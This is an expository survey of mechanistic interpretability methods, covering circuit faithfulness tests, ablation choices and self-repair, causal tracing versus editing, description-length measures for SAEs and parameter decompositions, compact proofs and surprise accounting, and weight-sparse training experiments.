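Researchers usually ask two things of a proposed circuit. It is *sufficient* if the model still performs the task when they ablate everything else, and *necessary* if the model fails when they ablate the circuit. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, express both as ratios of probabilities:

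$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit alone}}}{P_{\text{full model}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{circuit removed}}}{P_{\text{full model}}}.$$

A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$. In one example, a small language model was trained on children's stories with only eight active units allowed in each MLP layer. Given a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. A circuit of 11 units has $F = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$, so the probability of "eat" is about 0.93 with the circuit alone and 0.20 without it.

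The two tests can disagree. If either of two parts can do a job without the other, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The complete network always passes both tests, so a circuit is informative only if it is small. Removing a large number of parts will also damage most networks, whatever those parts do. Li and Subramani allow for this by removing a random set with the same number and types of parts:

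$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

If a model's accuracy is 80% when intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

Passing both tests shows that someone has found the right parts, but their explanation of what the parts do may still be wrong. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the explanation as well. Gao and colleagues describe two requirements. If two activations have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. If a part is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with its value on any other input must not affect performance either. One of their circuits closes a string in Python code with the type of quotation mark that opened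 it. If one node records only whether that mark was single or double, its value on a double-quoted string should be replaceable with its value on any other double-quoted string.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. They relied mainly on mean ablation, which is weaker than the second requirement because it tries only one replacement value. Full causal scrubbing also treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. If a path can go through or around each of 24 blocks, there are about 17 million paths.

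### How the replacement value changes the answer

Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to the store and John buys flowers for someone, whom the model should predict is "Mary". The score is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" with the circuit alone, as a percentage of the difference in the full model. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. Other reasonable ways to run the test, such as ablating connections instead of nodes or using resample ablation, produced some scores above 100% and others below 0%.

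The method of averaging also made a large difference. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt (50% and 200%) gives 125%.

Part of the problem is that different replacement values remove different information. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Gao and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model must determine whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Their paired prompts use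 the same variable name, so resampling from the other prompt never tests the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on one scale. Suppose a part has activation $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a false version of it, with midpoint $m$. A replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

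The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the part takes its value from the false statement. If $a = 1$ and $a' = -1$, zero ablation gives $\lambda = 0$ and removes the difference between true and false. If $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$, it gives $\lambda = -2$, which pushes the part further towards "false" than the false statement does. So the same method may disturb different parts by very different amounts.

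*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes using the constant that leaves the model with the lowest expected loss. This removes the arbitrary choice and gives the smallest estimate of a part's importance that any constant could give. Comparisons may be less sensitive to the method than individual scores. Li and Subramani used zero ablation but reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation.

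### Parts that compensate

Ablating a part can have little effect because other parts make up for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues explain it by separating a part's *total effect*, which includes every later change, from its *direct effect*, which is the change in the output when all other parts keep their original values. In their toy model, the output is $y = x + f$, and $x$ normally equals the input $u$. The backup part $f$ equals 0 when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to 0 has a direct effect of $-u$, but $f$ changes from 0 to $u$, so the total effect is zero and $x$ would appear to do nothing in an ablation.

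When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers in the middle of a language model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the answer had lost. Dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training, can't be the cause, because this model was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this effect, called self-repair, also follows ablations of single attention heads in several models and on ordinary text, though the amount varies from head to head.

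Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this compensation is present before the ablation. They studied how four language models judge statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Many later parts worked against these core units even in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the researchers reduced the core's signal. Up to a complete swap of true and false, a later part's contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line,

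$$c(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, a part with $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1$ lowers the correct answer's score by 0.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 when $\lambda = 0$. The part follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like a backup switching on. Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The tests cover a narrow task, but McGrath and colleagues also found roughly linear compensation.

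If this is right, a reader can find many of the compensating parts by studying the intact model. A locality score based only on total effects would still mislead them, because a part can look unimportant when many others compensate for its removal. Reporting the direct effect as well would help.

### Removing several parts together

Suppose the output is the larger of two activations that are always equal. Setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, but setting both to zero makes the output zero. Testing each activation separately would give a reader no reason to study either.

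Gao and colleagues found a milder case of redundancy in a circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Two attention layers write nearly the same signal. Setting the later layer's signal to zero raised the model's loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of the earlier layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Someone studying the circuit can therefore treat the two signals as one, although Gao and colleagues warn that merging parts this way can hide superposition.

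Changing several parts at once can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the models with two core units, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakly disturbing both at once changed the later parts by more than the two separate disturbances combined. A large network has too many combinations to check them all. The models that Li and Subramani studied have at least 229,376 MLP units each, which makes more than 26 billion pairs. Some methods for decomposing a model's weights instead use adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging combination.

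### Locating a fact and editing it

If a researcher has found where a model stores a fact, it seems natural that this should also be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption with *causal tracing*, which reverses the usual ablation. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle" in a sentence about which city it is in, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

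$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.54.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with the success of ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. In the most favourable variant, they trained the model to answer the noised sentence correctly,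 and tracing still explained only 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

One suggested explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and an edit in one layer can override information from others. Causal tracing may correctly show where the information is during a calculation without showing where an edit would work best.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that causal tracing effects and editing success are strongly correlated across the layers of one model, LLaDA (0.98), but much less so in another, Dream (0.33). Hase and colleagues compared different facts at the same layer, so the high figure doesn't contradict their result. Tracing could identify a good layer on average and still not help with a particular fact. It can also be unstable for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located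 the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. But *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that locating facts in individual units guides editing better than causal tracing does.

Changing a model's behaviour by editing one part is also weak evidence that the part originally produced that behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple editing method, heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness did much better than random ones. When the edits were optimised for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets were about as effective as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Wang and Veitch then optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen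 heads one at a time, and found five that were each enough on their own.

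## Description length: how short a faithful account of a mechanism can be

Ablation can show which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but a reader also needs an account of what those parts do together. Some networks need a much longer account than others. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down an account of a model and correct the account's errors. The *minimum description length principle*, or MDL, is to prefer the account with the smallest total. If a short account covers everything a network does, a reader should have less to learn.

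### Paying for the account and its errors

Picking one option out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits. A *two-part code* first spends bits on a general account of the data and then spends more on correcting it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{account}) + L(\text{errors} \mid \text{account}).$$

The eight-node graph has two full groups of four and one edge between them. There are 37,442,160 ways to place 13 edges among 28 pairs of nodes, so listing the edges takes about 25.2 bits. We could instead describe the graph as "two full groups and one bridge" and then specify which nodes form each group and which two the bridge joins. Eight nodes split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each split allows 16 bridges, so 560 graphs fit the description and picking one takes 9.1 bits.

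The short account is exact here, so the second part of the code costs nothing. Now suppose that one edge inside a group is missing and a second bridge has taken its place. The account is wrong about two of the 28 pairs, and naming them costs another 8.6 bits, for a total of 17.7. With four wrong pairs the total is 23.5 bits, and with six it is 27.7, so the plain list becomes the better choice. (I.e. the simple account is worth keeping only while it is mostly right.)

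These figures assume that sender and receiver have already agreed on the scheme "two full groups and one bridge". If they have instead agreed on a list of 1,000 patterns, choosing this one takes 10 more bits, which raises the total to 19. With a list of about 67,000 patterns, the saving disappears. But someone who designs a scheme after seeing the graph can give that graph a one-bit name, so a description length means little unless researchers fix the code beforehand and use the same one for every network they compare. The length of the scheme's own description matters less when the scheme covers a lot of data, because the sender sends that description only once.

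### A dictionary as a code for activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Suppose someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend. They can send the SAE's dictionary once and then, for each token (a word or piece of a word), a list of the active latents and their values. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active and each value takes $B$ bits, a rough upper limit on the cost per token is

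$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A publicly available SAE for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Describing a token takes 1,405 bits, counting 7 bits for each active latent's value plus the bits needed to identify that latent. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one latent active at a time. The formula then gives about 2,006 bits. (The paper's figure of 13,993 comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

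The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues justify by pointing out that this number doesn't grow with the amount of data. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the bits saved relative to the raw activations equal the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. But a dictionary with an entry for every sequence could never save as many bits as it takes to describe. And someone who wants to understand the whole model still has to study 25,000 latents, however few bits each one adds per token.

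SAE training usually rewards having few active latents, and the fewest active latents don't always give the fewest bits. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE can give each its own latent, or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Write $H(p)$ for the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability $p$ has happened. The costs are

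$$2H(0.1) \approx 0.938 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) \approx 0.954.$$

The three-latent version has fewer active latents on average (0.19 compared with 0.20), so its sparsity penalty is lower, but it takes more bits. If the features nearly always occur together, with both present on 9% of inputs, the third latent reduces the description length to 0.60 bits. MDL thus gives a criterion for *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones.

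Description length and the average number of active latents also rank hierarchical codes differently. Say half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A standard SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. This takes 1.62 bits, with 0.5 latents active on average. A hierarchical code first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits, but with 0.75 latents active on average.

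To see what the shortest description looks like, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest learned small dots. The SAE with the shortest description fell in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could be reused in several digits. The result is encouraging, but the judgement that strokes are more interpretable comes from looking at the pictures, and nobody tested whether the strokes helped a reader.

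### Splitting the weights instead

An SAE describes what a network represents but not how its weights compute it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore seeks a short description of the weights. Its method, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD), writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of $C$ components of the same length, and aims to find components such that only a few are needed for any given input.

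The cost of a component depends partly on its rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in the activations and writes a single direction to the next layer, and a rank-$r$ matrix is a sum of $r$ of these. If $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$, the idealised description length on input $x$ is

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}) \right).$$

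The first term is the number of bits needed to name the component, and the second measures its complexity. With $C = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 8$, two rank-one components that are always active together take 36 bits to describe, or 26 if we merge them into one component. The choice of $\alpha$ determines how finely the method divides the network, so the number of mechanisms it finds depends partly on that choice. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges into a single component, which is the original network, and at very large values every component has rank one. If two equally common rank-one components are active together half the time, merging them shortens the description only when $\alpha$ is below 5.

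APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error, including one whose mechanisms spanned two layers. It needs a lot of memory, since every component takes as much as the whole model. On a hand-built network that computes four functions, small changes to the training settings led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked.

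Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), needs less compute because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*. It also uses random ablations to test whether the model can do without the subcomponents SPD marks as unimportant. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that random ablations missed serious flaws. Their method, *adVersarial Parameter Decomposition* (VPD), instead uses a mixture of random and deliberately damaging ablations.

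VPD looks for components that meet four requirements:

- They add up to the original weights.
- Only a few of them are needed on any input.
- The model still gives the same output when someone removes any combination of the others, partly or completely.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Without it, someone could invent a component for every training input that produces the right output on that input alone, then add one last component to make the total match the original weights. Each input would need just one component, but the result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. It would give wrong outputs if a few of the supposedly unneeded components were left on. The requirement also exposes pairs of components that cancel out. If one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit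 unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3.

To test this, VPD trains a second network to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* $g_c$ on an input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). It then multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A needed subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while a removable one can have any strength from zero to full. SPD draws $r_c$ at random. VPD also searches for the values of $r_c$ that change the model's output the most, and trains the decomposition so that even these values change the output little.

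An adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add an error of size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. The errors cancel, but an adversary that removes only the circuits with negative errors leaves a total error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues want to rule out systematic flaws without letting the adversary exploit this kind of noise, so they make it use the same values for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition.

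Restricting subcomponents to rank one did not guarantee that they were simple. Some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, much as a single unit can store $f_1 - f_2$. VPD therefore adds a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent used half the time than for two subcomponents each used a quarter of the time.

### What the decomposition of a language model achieved

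Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They ended up with 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Each rank-one subcomponent contains 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so a reader studying one position would have to consider roughly 300,000 to 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices that VPD decomposed. However, writing down all 9,972 subcomponents takes 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the original matrices, so the description is short for a single input but not for the whole model.

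The short description also loses accuracy. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Resistance to adversarial ablation is limited too. The outputs differed from the original by a KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging values, and of 40.2 after 320 steps. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary would give at most 10.8. Removing certain combinations of "unneeded" subcomponents can therefore still severely damage the model's output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a reader would rarely encounter such a combination in practice.

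Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with *transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers using a few active latents. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting the parts. But VPD had been trained to match the model's final output, and the transcoders to match each layer separately. Once they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its advantage, and the best transcoders increased the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.42 for VPD in the same test.

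These transcoders did badly when the test conditions changed. Those trained with the original model's activations as input to each layer increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer instead received activations altered by the earlier replacements. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all versions of the test. The transcoders had apparently learned to produce the right output without closely copying what each layer does. Comparing size and accuracy in only one setting would have favoured the transcoders, even though they were less faithful.

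VPD's other advantage is that the number of parts it uses depends less on how many the researcher allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in regular use, while transcoders used nearly every latent they had. It is therefore more plausible that VPD's count reflects something about the model. On the odd-one-out test, with a language model as judge, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders when very small importance values were ignored.

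Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. They instead minimise the description length of the weights involved, which they concede is "merely a proxy measure". Two subcomponents may each be simple but interact in a complicated way when their outputs feed into the same MLP unit. The paper's graphs of one subcomponent's influence on another don't capture these interactions, and nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

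### Proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an account of a mechanism by what someone can prove with it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models average 99.92% accuracy. A proof here is a calculation on the weights that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, plus an argument that the guarantee holds. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

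Proving that a model is at least 0% accurate takes no calculation. Running it on all $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million, gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Better proofs use the mechanism. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to, so the model normally outputs the largest. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is correct on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be correct on the sequences that mix them. This reduces the number of cases from the order of $64^4$ to the order of $64^3$. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case and approximate the attention pattern by its single main direction.

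They wrote 102 proof strategies. Some representative ones are below, with the numbers of operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to specify the model's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
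| Check simpler sequences (cubic) | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Group small numbers (sub-cubic) | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified further | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. The large differences in proof length in the table support this. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The pattern is much weaker among the shorter proofs. For example, the fifth leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the third but is slightly longer.

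The third and fourth rows also show how much the guaranteed accuracy depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. When two terms depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each separately may assume that the number has two different values at once. The averaging trick reduces the resulting slack in the bound by moving the average of one term into the other before taking worst cases. For the same models, it doubles the guaranteed accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

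A proof's guarantee also depends on how faithfully it describes the model. Proofs that assumed the attention pattern had a single main direction gave better guarantees for models where this was closer to true, even when the proofs were the same length. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the small errors added up in the worst case to orders of magnitude more than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models, which they had already reverse-engineered.

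### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on formal explanations of neural networks, funded the work on compact proofs but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimates instead of guarantees. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern in them. A *heuristic explanation* of a network similarly assumes that the network's parts are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relationship. ARC's estimates of the largest-number models' accuracy were much closer to the true values than the proven minimums were.

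Proof length and guaranteed accuracy have different units, so it is unclear how much of one is worth giving up for the other. *Surprise accounting* puts both on one scale:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs and meet at a final gate, and the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so the total drops to

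$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. Describing it takes 15 more bits and raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 0.78125, for a total of 107.17 bits. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Describing this takes 7 bits and completes the explanation, because it shows that one half is exactly the negation of the other. Either a statement or its negation must be true, so no surprise remains and the total falls to 23 bits.

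If the goal were only to compress the circuit's outputs, "always TRUE" would be a far shorter description, but it would not explain why this particular arrangement of gates always gives TRUE. Similarly, a very short account of a network's behaviour can leave its mechanism unexplained, so what researchers choose to describe matters as much as the code they use to describe it.

The example also shows that total surprise is a poor measure of a reader's progress. A reader who has found the OR gate and the pattern of NOT gates has specified 16 of the final 23 bits. But finding the pattern lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and the large drop came only with the last step.

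### From short to easy

Description length can measure ease of study only if people understand shorter accounts more quickly. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components, they state that they assume longer causal graphs are harder to understand. This assumption is plausible, but none of the work described above tested it by timing readers.

A short description can still be hard to read, because bits measure only how much someone has to write down. For the eight-node graph, we could number the 560 graphs that fit the pattern and send only "graph 417". This takes 9.1 bits, exactly as many as naming the groups and the bridge, but the receiver has to work through the numbering to find out what the graph looks like. Compressed files are an extreme case. A good compression program removes any pattern it can use to shorten the file, so the result looks like random noise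 even though it contains the same information as the readable original.

Ayonrinde and colleagues deal with this by also requiring that the explanation of several latents together be the sum of their separate explanations, which they call *independent additivity*. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, so a reader can't study it if the meaning of each latent depends on which others are active. This requirement seems right to me for accounts meant for readers, but it restricts their form, and an account that satisfies it may be longer than one that doesn't.

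No one can calculate the true minimum either. The length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, and no program can compute this for all data. If one could, a program much shorter than a million bits could use it to find and print the first string that no program shorter than a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction.

In practice, every measured description length is only an upper limit. The Boolean circuit appeared to need 107 bits until someone noticed how its AND and OR gates were arranged. ARC could say that 23 bits was probably the minimum only because the person who wrote the example had also built the circuit. For a trained network, a long description may mean that the network is complicated or that nobody has found the right pattern yet. This is awkward for a metric that should predict how hard a network will be to understand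 before anyone has understood it. Automatic methods such as VPD partly avoid this problem because they can produce a figure for an unstudied network, but that figure still depends on how well the search went.

The last difficulty is that the length of an account depends on the language it is written in. Minimum lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. This difference hardly matters for enormous amounts of data, but a translator can easily take thousands of bits, and the description "two full groups and one bridge" saved only 16.

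Readers differ in the same way. Someone who knows De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating AND and OR, can follow the 23-bit explanation of the circuit quickly, but anyone else has to learn the laws first or check the cases by hand. An AI agent and a human researcher could also find different accounts short, and rank the same two networks differently. Researchers could design a code for a particular reader, with short names for ideas the reader knows and long names for the rest. That code would probably predict the reader's effort better, but it would require a list of the reader's concepts, which a label-free metric is meant to avoid.

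## Training experiments: do models built to score well come apart more easily?

There are arguments that a network should be easier to study if it scores better on sparsity, modularity, causal locality or description length. Researchers can test these arguments by training a model to score well on one measure and then checking whether it also becomes easier to study by some other measure. Most of these experiments concern sparsity or modularity, and researchers usually measure the size of the circuits that an algorithm extracts. One study instead measures how accurately a language model can describe single weights. None of the experiments compared how long people take to study a specially trained model and an ordinary one of equal ability.

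### Training a language model with few weights

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of entries they kept over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

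To measure the result, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that can do it. A node in the circuit is a single unit, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising a combination of task loss and circuit size, and it removes the others by mean ablation. It stops at a fixed loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The outcome is the number of edges left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

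Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Matching on pretraining loss matters because a worse model might have simple circuits simply by doing less.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Some of this gap comes from hardware, because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software would help but don't expect sparse models ever to catch up with dense ones, so they rule out training a frontier model this way. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers had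 trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer also improved predictions but generally made the circuits bigger.

A second measure of how easy a model is to study gave the opposite result. Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with one of two values, to test whether a reader could describe each node as simply on or off. At a fixed total size, this worked better in models with more nonzero weights. Although the results were very noisy, they suggest that a sparser model can have fewer connections to read but activations that are harder to summarise.

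### Three circuits, a day each

Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits by hand. The simplest closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and they draw it in full with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one unit becomes active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
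2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to decide where to look and the second unit's signal as the information to copy. At the end of the string, the head therefore looks back at the opening mark and copies its type.
3. The copied signal raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

In this account, the head's query, the signal the last position uses to search the earlier text, is constant. Fixing the query raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output altogether. The simplification therefore loses about 18% of what the head contributes, a tolerable but not negligible share.

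Forty-one edges connect the two units and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A reader who started from these units and channels without knowing the task would have to rule out the other 32. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could do this.

Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about the bracket-nesting circuit, which they think would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the quotation-mark circuit, so it would be the easier of the two if judged by size alone. But its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

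The explanation of the bracket circuit has still passed a demanding test. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two opening brackets in 40 tokens and one in 20 tokens both average 0.05, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists, and the model does fail on them, even with the whole network intact. Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. An unmatched bracket in a code comment can also cause the sparse model to treat a flat list as nested.

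Each of the three circuits took roughly a researcher-day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and running experiments to check the descriptions. This is the only measure of reader time in any of these training experiments. It can't show that smaller circuits are quicker to understand, because Gao and colleagues chose the three for their apparent simplicity and nobody timed the same work on a dense model. A dense circuit with 16 times as many edges might take 16 days, or two, or be impossible to understand. Even among the three, the rounded figure of a day covers parts with 41, 100 and 1,500 edges, so it doesn't show how effort grows with size.

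### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The pruned circuits also may not show how the models really work. Drori (2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*) trained similar two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing "him" or "her", all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third task, choosing a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

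Drori then used the pruning algorithm to find a circuit for a nonsense task the model had never learned. The circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The algorithm must have built this circuit from parts that normally do other things. Some nodes in circuits for real tasks also had a different meaning after pruning than in the full model.

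Another experiment shows how this could mislead a reader. In the sentence "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs on one model, 77 reached the target loss. Many of them produced circuits that used only this shortcut and gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave it a probability of 0.81. Someone who studied one of these circuits would quickly reach a short, readable account that misdescribes the full model.

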